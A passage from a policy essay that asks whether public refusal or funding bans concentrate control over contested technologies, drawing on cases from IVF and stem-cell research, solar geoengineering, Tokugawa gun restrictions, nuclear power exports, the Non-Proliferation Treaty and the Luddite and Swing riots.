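Ending public funding doesn't always concentrate control over a technology. If no private backer is interested, the research ends, and some donors insist on sharing the results. Publicly funded inventions can also be patented. Since 1980, the Bayh-Dole Act has allowed American universities to patent inventions made with federal grants, though the government keeps the right to use them itself.

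### American fertility clinics

After the Supreme Court legalised abortion throughout the United States in 1973, opponents of abortion turned their attention to research on fetuses and embryos. According to Boonstra's *Human Embryo and Fetal Research*, one of the contested fields was in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory and place the embryo in the womb. From 1975, an Ethics Advisory Board had to approve every application for federal money to study IVF.

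At first this nearly stopped American research. Doctors in Britain delivered the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, in 1978, while American experiments had "virtually ceased" for lack of money, according to Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research*. The board decided in 1979 that the government could fund such work, but officials let its charter lapse in 1980 before it had approved any projects. No application could succeed without the board, so the lapse effectively banned funding. Congress cleared the way for federal money in 1993. Little more than a year later it banned funding for research that destroys human embryos or puts them at serious risk, and it has kept that ban since.

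Private clinics offered IVF anyway. The first American IVF baby was born in December 1981, and by 1988 the country had 169 IVF programmes. Patients' fees, drug companies and university budgets paid for what research there was. Fewer than one egg retrieval in ten led to a live birth, and the basic research that might have improved those odds was short of money. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a working ethics board would have received more than 100 grant applications.

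The funding ban left American IVF to less accountable providers, but it didn't reduce their number. If the 169 programmes had all been the same size, the national HHI, a measure of market concentration with a maximum of 10,000, would have been 10,000/169, or about 59. Local markets were much more concentrated, because patients could choose only among clinics they could reach, but no company controlled IVF nationally. Chains backed by private equity have bought many clinics more recently, but too long after 1980 for the funding ban to be an obvious cause.

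The clinics had few duties to the federal government. A 1992 law made them report their success rates, according to *The Impact of Federal Funding Cuts* by the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM). The Stanford law professor Hank Greely told Gitschier in *The Ethics of Our Inquiry* that American assisted reproduction was "almost entirely" unregulated. The federal government now has fewer staff to support the reporting law, because the Trump administration has eliminated the team that monitored these treatments, according to ASRM's *The U.S. Federal Government and Reproductive Health*.

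The government could regulate private clinics without funding them, and did so in 2001. Some clinics had been injecting material from young donors' eggs into the eggs of older women, and the FDA announced that such experiments needed the same permission as trials of a new drug. *Expected advances in human fertility treatments and their likely translational consequences* argues that this instantly made the research unaffordable for IVF centres. With no public money to help researchers comply, the rule mostly ended the work.

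### Britain's licensing authority

Britain's early history was similar. In 1971 the Medical Research Council, the main public funder, refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, the scientist and the surgeon behind Louise Brown's birth. They relied largely on private money, and in 1980 they opened a private clinic.

The two countries then diverged. In 1982, after growing alarm in the press, the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into IVF and embryo research. *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* describes how officials wanted a chair from outside medicine and appointed a committee made up mostly of people who were neither doctors nor scientists. Warnock thought outside scrutiny would also help researchers, by reassuring the public "that no nameless horrors are going on in laboratories". Her 1984 report recommended a licensing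 authority and a ban on keeping embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

Opponents of embryo research nearly won a complete ban in Britain. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 in favour of one, but the bill ran out of time. Parliament instead passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, which set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). *The embryo as moral work object* argues that creating this regulator was crucial to getting the Act passed, because it made scientists answerable to the public. Pressure from opponents helps to explain why Britain has a regulator.

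Every British IVF clinic and embryo research project needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), whether its funding is public or private. Patients pay privately for most IVF in Britain, so public ownership can't explain why Britain differs from the United States. The HFEA has no power over prices, however, and clinics still sell extra treatments with little evidence behind them.

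Britain also found a way to continue work similar to the experiments the FDA stopped. In 2015 Parliament legalised mitochondrial donation, which combines the parents' nuclear DNA with a donor's egg to prevent certain inherited diseases. The HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle, which reported eight births in July 2025. The Newcastle researchers had a better regulator than the American clinics, but they also had charitable and public funding, which the American clinics lacked.

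### Who owned embryonic stem cells

American stem-cell research is a better test of whether a funding ban gives control to a patent holder. In 1998 James Thomson, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin, isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any kind of cell in the body. He couldn't use federal money because the work destroyed embryos. Geron, a Californian biotechnology company, paid for much of it and received exclusive commercial rights to several types of cell grown from Thomson's stem cells. The university's patent foundation, known as WARF, obtained patents so broad that American laboratories needed its permission even to use embryonic stem cells they had derived themselves.

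The funding ban explains Geron's licence much better than the patents. Thomson's patents grew out of earlier research on monkeys, which the federal government had helped to fund. Without the ban, WARF would almost certainly still have applied for them, but Thomson could have sought federal grants and would have had less need of a company that wanted exclusive rights.

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. A cell line is a population of cells, all descended from one embryo, that keeps dividing in the laboratory. The government had not yet funded any such research, so the decision was a compromise. Bush said that more than 60 lines would qualify, but by 2004 only 17 were available, according to Relias Media's *Federal ethics council releases report on ART*. The Wisconsin Alumni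 Research Foundation (WARF) owned five of the eligible lines. It charged academic laboratories $5,000 for a sample and companies far more for a licence. Limiting funding to existing lines made it harder for federally funded researchers to avoid the owners of those lines.

The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated in 2012 that American output of human embryonic stem cell research fell 35–40% short of what they would have expected without President George W. Bush's 2001 limits on federal funding. Most of the shortfall came in 2001–03. Researchers at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators then led the recovery. The limits therefore seem to have concentrated the research in institutions with other sources of money, at least for a time.

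Harvard used its private money quite differently from Geron. In March 2004 the biologist Douglas Melton announced 17 new cell lines, which he intended to share free with other scientists for noncommercial research. Other laboratories still couldn't study the lines with federal money, so they needed private funds of their own to use them.

California then replaced much of the missing public money. In November 2004 its voters approved borrowing $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. The planned average of $300 million a year was more than ten times what the federal government was spending on human embryonic stem cells. Lawsuits by opponents delayed the main borrowing until 2007. The new state institute required grant recipients to share materials and give the state part of any large licensing income. California also required a review committee to approve embryonic stem-cell research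 that the institute didn't fund.

The money spread the work among many more laboratories, but it did not remove the patents. A Californian consumer group challenged them in 2006, arguing partly that WARF would be taxing research Californians had already paid for. In January 2007 WARF agreed to let companies sponsor university research without buying a licence. The patent office upheld the main claims the next year. The patent holders' position also weakened when scientists learned to make similar cells from adult skin and when President Obama lifted Bush's limits in 2009, so California deserves only part of the credit. In 2011 its institute even agreed to lend Geron $25 million, six months before Geron abandoned its stem-cell programme.

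### Harvard's balloon experiment and Stardust

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight into space. The best-studied method would release fine particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. In 2014 Harvard researchers proposed a small test called the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). A balloon would release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, less material than a typical plane flight emits, and instruments would record the effects.

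Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, describes how openly Harvard ran its SCoPEx project. She served on an independent committee that the university set up in 2019 to advise on safety, legal compliance and public engagement. The committee also reviewed the project's finances and scientific merit, according to Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024). The project's private donors included Bill Gates, according to The Harvard Crimson (2021). Opponents thus stopped a privately supported experiment that had most of the safeguards that usually come with public money.

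In 2021 the team planned to test the balloon over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. The Swedish Space Corporation suspended the flight under pressure from the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region. Harvard suspended the project in August 2023 and cancelled it in March 2024. Scientific American reported that Frank Keutsch, one of the project's leaders, said it was time to pursue other research, so opposition may not have been the only reason. Still, a university is easy to pressure, as Hoechst was over the abortion pill, because it has so much else to protect.

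By then a company was already working on the same idea. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, has raised $75 million, more than any government or charity has spent on or committed to solar geoengineering. SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?* ranks the British government second with $64.2 million and the American government fifth with $26.5 million. Philanthropists account for about 41% of the money from the ten largest funders, governments for 37% and Stardust's investors for 22%. Most of the money is therefore private, but most of that private money comes from philanthropists, who have no product to sell.

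Stardust wants governments as its customers and has hired a Washington lobbying firm, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026). It required scientists to sign nondisclosure agreements before they could study its technology. In May 2026 it revealed that its particles are amorphous silica, half a micron wide, and posted six papers it planned to submit to journals. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) also describes a 2023 investor presentation that forecast full deployment by 2035 and annual revenue of about $1.5 billion. The company says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking.

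A patent on its particle wouldn't give Stardust control of solar geoengineering, because governments could use sulphates instead. Keith and Visioni, two scientists who have studied the subject for decades, think sulphates are the safer choice because researchers understand them much better. Stardust would have much more control if governments approved its particle and rejected sulphates. That control would come from a safety decision, as Monsanto's did with Indian cotton.

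### Would Stardust have come anyway?

Temple's *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* quotes Gernot Wagner, a former director of Harvard's geoengineering programme, as saying that the withdrawal of responsible researchers gives "ample room for irresponsible actors". Talati warns that if open research can't succeed, companies or armed forces will do the work out of public view. She notes that some scientists are considering being less transparent because open projects have attracted so much controversy.

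Stardust's founders incorporated the company in early 2023, months before Harvard suspended SCoPEx, so the suspension can't explain why they started it. In Heatmap News' *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*, they say they were partly inspired by a 2021 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which recommended a federal research programme. So a call for public research helped to attract a private company. The founders have an interest in presenting themselves as responding to a public need, but nothing in their account suggests that they were waiting for Harvard to fail.

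*Solar geoengineering for profit* (2025), from the campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, calls private entry predictable and points out that companies build on published academic work. Legal Planet's *Should There Be a 'Non-Use' Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?* explains that the campaign has asked governments to refuse public funding, outdoor experiments and patents. A government that agreed to all of this would obstruct Stardust as well as Harvard. Nobody has tried the full proposal, but a partial victory was always more likely, and it leaves private companies with the advantage.

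Stardust would probably have emerged even without the opposition. But the opposition may have made the company more important by leaving it with fewer public competitors and leaving others with less independent evidence to check its claims. One of its two particles has a core of calcium carbonate, the material SCoPEx was going to test. Those results would have been public, though they might not have applied directly to a particle coated in silica.

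### Whether money or rules matter more

Britain is now the largest public funder of solar geoengineering. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £56.8 million programme that includes five small outdoor experiments, which an independent committee oversees. But ARIA can oversee only the research it funds. Britain has no licensing law for geoengineering like the one it applies to embryos, so a private company could ignore the committee.

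University of Houston Law Center (2026) counts 133 bills in 38 American states since 2023 to prohibit solar geoengineering, weather modification or both. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Louisiana's law, as quoted in Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 189* (2026), begins "No person shall", so it covers companies as well as universities. It rules out even a small, supervised university test, and it can't keep out particles that someone releases elsewhere.

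| Case | Public money | Rules for private work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American IVF in the 1980s | Almost none | Very few | Many clinics, little oversight |
| British IVF since the 1990 Act | Some | Licence for everyone | Mostly private, but supervised |
| American experiments with donor egg material after 2001 | None | FDA permission | Most work stopped |
| Californian stem-cell research after 2004 | State grants | Review committees | More laboratories, same patents |
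| British geoengineering in 2026 | £56.8 million | No special licence | Supervision of public projects only |

Comparing British and American IVF suggests that accountability suffers more when private work has no rules than when it loses public money. Patients pay for most treatment in both countries, but only Britain required every clinic to get a licence. The countries also differ in other ways, including the strength of their anti-abortion movements, so this is far from a controlled experiment. ARIA's situation supports the same conclusion, because its generous budget gives it no authority over anyone else.

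Public money seems to affect mainly how many people can take part in contested research. When the federal government limited its stem-cell funding, scientists at rich universities found other money more easily, and California's grants later brought in many more laboratories. Regulation without public funding can also end a field, as the FDA's rules did with the egg experiments. A government that wants a contested technology to stop may be content with that result, but one that only wants to avoid involvement should be more worried, because a funding ban alone leaves private researchers free to continue on their own terms.

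Some American policymakers are now considering permits, which would allow supervised geoengineering research and prohibit the rest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) describes Alaska as moving in this direction after considering a ban. International rules are further off. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) notes that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on the subject and adopted neither. Stardust says it will deploy its particles only under government-led rules, but it hasn't said which governments or how many would have to agree.

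## Bans, state monopolies and production in other countries

Louisiana's ban on solar geoengineering applies to everyone in the state, but only within its borders. Every ban has some limit of this kind, and the limit can concentrate control in two ways. Production may continue where the ban doesn't apply, leaving buyers with fewer or less friendly suppliers. Or the government that enforces the ban may exempt itself and keep a supply that nobody else can legally have.

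### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The best-known case of a government keeping such a supply comes from Japan. By the traditional account, Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, and Japanese smiths were making copies within two years. The guns spread quickly because Japan was in a long civil war. Tokugawa Ieyasu eventually won it, and his family ruled as shoguns, or military rulers, until the 1860s.

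In his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*, Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, popularized the view that the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and went back to the sword for more than 200 years. He hoped their example would encourage people who wanted to control nuclear weapons.

In Perrin's account, guns disappeared in Japan "without ever being officially proscribed" (Kirkus Reviews, 1979). In 1607 the shogunate made Nagahama, a town of gunsmiths, the only authorised place to make guns and gunpowder, and every order needed government approval. A commissioner paid the smiths a stipend whether or not they made guns, so they had less reason to sell any secretly. The shogunate could then shrink the industry by approving fewer orders.

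Gun production did fall. In Sakai, another large gunmaking centre, smiths made 3,883 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year by 1700. The shogunate still needed guns for its own arsenals, according to *Guns as Status Symbols*, a text from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT). The shogunate also made gunfire part of its New Year ceremonies.

Japanese historians have rejected much of the rest since the 1980s, but their work has had little effect on gun-control debates in English, as Enomoto (2018) complains in *Giving Up the Gun?*. Villagers kept large numbers of guns, mainly to kill or scare off the deer and boar that ate their crops. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the warrior class had 200. By one estimate, 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation across the country throughout the Tokugawa period. After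 a major uprising in 1637–38, in which about 14,000 villagers fought, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the remaining rebels, but his successor gave them back the next year.

Control over use was quite local. Village guns nominally belonged to the regional lord, who kept a register, but the villagers largely decided who could have one. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year. The village judged him selfish and gave the gun to someone more trustworthy.

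The shogunate's control over supply was also weaker than Perrin supposed. The privileged smiths of Sakai and Kunitomo, a gunmaking village near Nagahama, could not take private orders without permission, and they lost rural customers to local smiths who ignored the rules. The old centres didn't gain the right to accept private orders until the 1730s and 1740s. When officials searched for unregistered "hidden guns" in the early nineteenth century, they mostly registered them without punishing the owners.

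Rulers, not the public, led this refusal. The shogunate wanted to keep guns from lords who had fought against it, and the lords were happy to limit what villagers could have. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, warns English-speaking readers against imagining that an enlightened nation recoiled from the carnage, and says the people who objected were "a haughty warrior caste". Armies at peace also need few new guns, so orders would probably have fallen even without restrictions.

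The case therefore shows that a government can strengthen its own position by restricting a technology, but not that public refusal concentrates control. It also shows that such a monopoly depends on keeping out foreign suppliers. The shogunate had closed most foreign trade by 1639. After American warships forced Japan to reopen in the 1850s, the lords of Satsuma and Chōshū bought modern Western rifles, and in 1868 they overthrew the shogunate.

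### Austria and Germany give up nuclear power

The public clearly led some of the refusals of nuclear power. On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month, and the plant's reactor has never produced electricity.

The vote had almost no effect on who supplied the world with reactors. Austria didn't export any, and the German company that built Zwentendorf lost only one small customer. Austrians gained control over which plants ran in their own country, but they still import electricity from neighbours with nuclear plants. They also failed to stop the Czech plant at Temelín, near the border, from starting in 2000.

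Germany is a better test because it already had a reactor industry. In 2000, a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the deadlines in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, as huge crowds protested in German cities. The last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023.

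Siemens, which had built most of Germany's reactors, announced in September 2011 that it would leave the nuclear business. Its chief executive, Peter Löscher, said this was a response to the clear position of German society and politics. In this case, public refusal removed a potential supplier.

But Siemens was hardly an independent competitor by then. It had put its reactor business into a joint venture with the French company Framatome in 2001. In 2009 it decided to leave that venture and signed a preliminary agreement to work with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation. It dropped that plan too in 2011. Without Germany's nuclear exit, Siemens might well have strengthened Rosatom, which now dominates reactor exports.

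Germany had not started building a reactor since 1982, when work began on the three that closed in 2023, so the exit did not cancel a large programme of new reactors either.

### Who builds reactors now

The *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, a yearly survey by independent and mostly critical analysts, counted 73 reactors under construction on 1 July 2026. *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026) summarises its figures. Green is an Australian anti-nuclear campaigner, but other sources agree on the main pattern. Of the reactors that started construction in the past decade, 94% were of Chinese or Russian design, according to the *Global Energy Review 2026* from the International Energy Agency (IEA).

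| Supplier's country | Reactors under construction at home | Reactors under construction abroad |
|---|---|---|
| China | 37, including some that Russia supplies | 1 |
| Russia | 7 | 22 |
| South Korea | 3 (January 2026) | 0 |
| France | 0 | 2 |
| United States, with Japan | 0 | 1 |

Russia is building 22 of the 26 reactors (85%) that companies are building outside their own countries. The HHI of that export market is about 7,250, far higher than any in the seed industry. Russia's share of all 73 reactors is only 40%. Income Magazine's *Studiu*, a Romanian report on the same survey, lists one fewer reactor for Rosatom.

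Rosatom claims almost 90% of the export market for reactors. OSW, a Warsaw institute that studies Russia and its neighbours, disputes this figure in *An uncertain future for Rosatom's nuclear technology exports* (2026), pointing to the many reactors that other countries build for themselves. But a country with no reactor industry can't build its own, so the export figure is the better guide to its options.

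Market share also does not measure how much control a supplier keeps after construction. In India and China, local companies run the plants that Rosatom helps to build. In Turkey, Rosatom owns the Akkuyu plant and will still own it after it opens. It has replaced a Turkish construction contractor with a Russian one, which OSW takes as a sign that the Turkish government has little influence over the project.

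### Opposition, costs and state loans

In the United States, orders for new reactors had dried up before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and construction costs had risen sharply. This timing does not fit well with the claim that Western publics turned against nuclear power and so handed the industry to Russia and China.

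Cheap gas later did more than political opposition to close the Vermont Yankee reactor. In 2010 Vermont's senate voted 26 to 4 against letting it run beyond 2012. The owner, Entergy, spent a good deal on legal fees but won its lawsuit, and an appeals court upheld most of the ruling in August 2013. Two weeks later Entergy announced that it would close the plant anyway, mainly because fracking had made gas so cheap that the reactor couldn't compete.

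The Western companies did worst in countries whose governments wanted reactors. Framatome and Siemens built Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, which was due in 2009 and began regular operation in April 2023. Flamanville 3 in France was 12 years late and cost about four times its original budget. Two reactors at Vogtle, in the American state of Georgia, took seven years longer than planned, and their designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. *The Geopolitics of Russia's Civil Nuclear Exports Four Years into the War* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Finnish and French overruns improved Russia's reputation as a reactor builder.

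Opposition may have contributed to these failures indirectly. A company that builds a reactor every few years keeps its welders, engineers and suppliers in practice, and refusals in Germany, Italy and elsewhere meant fewer orders. Protesters and lawsuits can also delay construction, which adds to the interest a developer pays on billions of dollars. South Korea kept building reactors and completed four in the United Arab Emirates between 2020 and 2024. That suggests practice is important, although Korean costs are lower for other reasons too.

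Russia leads in poorer countries mostly because of the financing it offers. Rosatom can design a plant, build it, train the staff and supply the fuel, and the Russian state lends the buyer most of the cost at low interest. Bangladesh's first nuclear plant costs $12.65 billion, and according to CSIS, Russian loans cover 90% of it. Western companies usually have to assemble a consortium and ask the host country to find part of the money.

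Here a refusal probably did help to concentrate supply. For decades the World Bank lent nothing for nuclear power, and in 2013 its president, Jim Yong Kim, said the bank did not support it. Bangladesh and Egypt therefore couldn't borrow from the largest development lender for their reactors. But the bank's budget was small compared with the cost of several reactors, so its loans would probably have reduced Russia's advantage without removing it.

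China's programme has even less to do with Western opinion. Its government wanted electricity and a domestic nuclear industry, and it would surely have built most of its reactors even if Germany had closed none. From 2005 to 2024, 104 reactors opened worldwide and 101 closed, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). China opened 51 and closed none, while the rest of the world had a net loss of 48. Closures in countries that rejected nuclear power account for part of that loss, so refusal raised China's share of operating reactors, but it had much less effect on who could build new ones.

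### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Several institutions that refused nuclear power have recently started to reverse their decisions. Belgium's parliament repealed its nuclear phase-out law in May 2025, and the World Bank agreed in June to lend for nuclear power again. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. In an August referendum, about 74% of voters wanted to restart it, but turnout was too low for the result to count. nuclear-news' *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out* (2026) describes what the government has begun since then as "a potential reversal".

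So far, these changes haven't brought reactors back. We would expect a fairly quick return if public refusal had been the main obstacle. Belgium still closed two reactors in 2025 after the repeal. More than 20 countries, including the United States, Britain and France, promised in 2023 to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. In *The state of nuclear power in 2026* (2026), an essay republished by nuclear-news, the economist John Quiggin finds that the promise has led to one final investment decision, for two reactors at Sizewell in England. Quiggin is a long-standing critic of nuclear power, and three years is a short time in this industry. But even the World Nuclear Association, which represents nuclear companies and is much more optimistic, says in its *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) that tripling capacity would eventually require building about six times faster than today.

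Russia's lead may shrink for reasons unrelated to public opinion. CSIS counts only one new Russian construction contract, with Uzbekistan, since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and OSW considered that deal unfinished in January 2026. Finland cancelled a Russian plant in May 2022. Turkey is considering South Korea for its second nuclear site and China for its third. Kazakhstan chose Russia for its first plant and China for the next two. South Korea also won a contract for two reactors in the Czech Republic in June 2025. A buyer that refuses one supplier, or threatens to, can spread control more widely if other suppliers are available.

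### What decides whether production moves

Economists call the replacement of restricted production by production elsewhere "leakage". Suppose a country with a small share of the world market stops making something. The price rises slightly, other producers make more and some buyers do without. The fraction of the lost output that other producers replace is roughly

L = s/(s + d)

Here s is the percentage by which other producers increase output when the price rises by 1%, and d is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. If s is 2 and d is 1, other producers replace two-thirds of the output the refusing country gives up. If s is only 0.25 because they find it hard to expand, and d is still 1, they replace a fifth.

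The number of capable producers largely determines s. Any competent blacksmith in Japan could copy a matchlock, so restricting a few famous workshops left many others able to make one. Only a handful of companies can build a large reactor, and if they all refused, a newcomer would need many years to replace them. But a single willing exporter backed by a rich government can undo much of the effect of the others' refusal, and it then faces less competition.

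The effect of a ban also depends on whether the product can be transported over long distances. Electricity from a new reactor in Bangladesh can't replace the output of a closed one in Bavaria. Germany could replace its nuclear power with electricity from its own wind farms, solar panels and coal plants, or from its neighbours. It became a net importer of electricity in 2023, partly because of the nuclear exit and partly because neighbouring countries could produce power more cheaply.

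A visible activity is easier to stop abroad, because other governments can tell who is doing it. The 16 reactors that started up between 2023 and 2025 took 10.9 years to build on average, according to Green, and satellites can photograph a construction site throughout. Smaller activities are harder to find. Iran hid a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz until an opposition group exposed it in 2002.

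A refusing country can also influence foreign producers if they need its customers or its supplies. European shoppers' dislike of genetically modified crops spread to Africa because African farmers wanted to sell to Europe. Western governments have had less success against Rosatom. When Germany delayed an export permit for Siemens Energy's electrical equipment for Turkey's Akkuyu nuclear plant, Rosatom bought replacements from China. An American bank created a much more serious obstacle by freezing $2 billion meant for the plant, but the US government granted an exemption after Turkey appealed.

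For fuel, by contrast, the United States and the European Union depend partly on Russia, and a country has little power to stop production abroad while it still buys from the producer. In 2024 Russia supplied about 20% of the enriched uranium that American reactors needed and 15% of deliveries to the European Union, according to OSW. Congress banned Russian uranium that year but allowed exceptions until the end of 2027, because American utilities couldn't replace it at once. The European Union has not imposed effective sanctions on Rosatom.

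### A treaty with five exceptions

Governments can limit leakage by agreeing to refuse a technology together. The most important agreement of this kind is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

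The treaty exempts any member that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons, though Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. This resembles the shogunate's exempt supply, except that nearly all the countries without an exemption agreed to the arrangement.

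The countries that agreed not to build nuclear weapons had good reasons to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each is safer if its neighbours make the same commitment, and refusing to sign couldn't have made the five recognised nuclear powers disarm. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991.

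The treaty only partly explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Many never wanted them, and others relied on an American promise to defend them. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret weapons programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, and both agreed partly because they depended on it for protection and nuclear supplies. But the treaty gave governments a reason to insist on inspections without singling out one suspect, and inspections made cheating harder to hide. Without the treaty, more countries would probably have nuclear weapons, which would make control of them less concentrated but increase the danger.

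Control of key inputs made the promises easier to enforce. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions on sales of reactors, fuel and sensitive equipment. These conditions helped slow the spread of weapons, but they also let the exporters decide who deserved an exception. In 2008, the United States persuaded them to make one for India, which still hadn't signed the treaty.

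Civilian reactor building is also concentrated among nuclear-armed states. Ihédate (2026) found in *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers* that on 1 January 2026, 63 of the 66 reactors under construction were either in these states or being built by companies they controlled. The other three were in South Korea. The treaty does not explain this well, because China alone had 36 of the reactors and countries without nuclear weapons are free to build reactors under inspection. Restrictions on enrichment may still favour the established suppliers, since a customer that can't make its own fuel has to buy it.

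The exempt countries have been slow to give up their nuclear weapons. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, but Russia and the United States still own nearly nine-tenths of them. The last treaty limiting those two arsenals expired in February 2026. Any agreement that exempts its enforcers, as an international pause on AI might, needs a stronger commitment than Article VI if the exemption is meant to be temporary.

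In 2017, after a long campaign by disarmament groups, 122 governments without nuclear weapons voted for a treaty that bans the weapons for everyone. More than 70 countries have since joined it, none of which has nuclear weapons.

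## Workers who fought machines and workers who bargained over them

Governments without nuclear weapons had little to offer the governments that kept them. Workers facing a new machine are often in a stronger position, because the owner may need them to run it, or to keep the old equipment going until the new machine works properly. Some workers have used that power to keep machines out, while others have used it to set terms for their use.

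### What the Luddites attacked

The Luddite attacks began in March 1811 in the villages around Nottingham, where knitters made stockings on hand-operated frames. The stocking frame was more than 200 years old, and the knitters did not object to it. Most of them rented their frames from merchants called hosiers, who also bought the finished goods. The knitters objected to hosiers cutting piece rates, paying in goods instead of money and hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship. Some hosiers also sold "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from pieces of wide knitted cloth, which soon fell apart and damaged the whole trade's reputation.

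The Luddites often broke the frames of a hosier who paid too little and spared those of a neighbour who paid the customary rate. Trade unions were illegal at the time, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm later called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot". By February 1812 the Luddites had broken about 1,000 of the roughly 25,000 frames in the Midlands.

In Yorkshire, workers attacked labour-saving machines. Skilled men called croppers finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with heavy hand shears. Gig mills and shearing frames did the same work with far fewer people. The croppers had spent years asking Parliament to enforce a law from the 1550s that banned gig mills, but Parliament repealed the old woollen laws in 1809. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked factories that used steam-powered looms, sometimes during riots over the price of food.

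In 1812 the Midland knitters also asked Parliament for a law against cut-ups and payment in goods. The House of Commons passed a much weaker bill, and the House of Lords rejected it in July.

By then the government had sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties and made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 a special court at York had 17 men hanged, three of them for murdering a mill owner, William Horsfall. The last big raid came in June 1816, when Luddites wrecked more than 50 machines at John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat moved his business to Devon, though he had probably started planning this before the raid.

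### Who owned the machines afterwards

Repression best explains why the attacks ended in Yorkshire, where few followed the executions. It is a weaker explanation for Nottinghamshire, where most frame-breaking stopped in February 1812, a month before the death penalty became law. Thousands of soldiers had already arrived by then, but the knitters had also won higher rates from some hosiers.

The knitters' pay fell again because the trade was easy to learn and attracted too many people. By 1844 Britain had about 48,000 stocking frames, mostly in homes and small workshops, and knitters kept paying rent for them until Parliament abolished the practice in 1874. The hosiers owned most of the frames both before and after the rising.

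The croppers lost much more. Between 1806 and 1817, the number of gig mills in Yorkshire rose from 5 to 72, and mechanical shears from about 100 to 1,462. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 were out of work by 1817 and another 1,445 had only part-time work. The attacks may have delayed the machines at some mills, but machine finishing was cheaper and any clothier with the money could buy the equipment. Market forces would probably have ruined the trade within a few years even if the government had sent no soldiers.

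The same is true of weaving. The number of power looms in Britain rose from about 2,400 in 1813 to 14,000 in 1820 and 100,000 in 1833. Early power looms wove fine cloth badly, which explains their slow start at least as well as the riots do.

Brookings describes a few business owners taking control, which fits a single village better than the whole industry. In 1841 Lancashire alone had around 1,000 cotton firms, and if they had all been the same size, the HHI would have been about 10. Control had passed from the people who worked the machines to the people who owned them, but there were many owners. Neither the C4 nor the HHI measures this kind of change. The shift happened both in trades where workers broke machines and in trades where they didn't, so machine-breaking can't have been its main cause.

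### The Swing riots

Farm labourers in southern England broke machines on a larger scale in 1830. They attacked threshing machines, which separate grain from its husk. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let one person do the work of about five. The riots took their name from "Captain Swing", the imaginary leader whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers.

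Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They found machines in 466 parishes by searching 60 regional newspapers for advertisements, added others from farming surveys, and matched the locations to records of more than 3,000 incidents. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without one.

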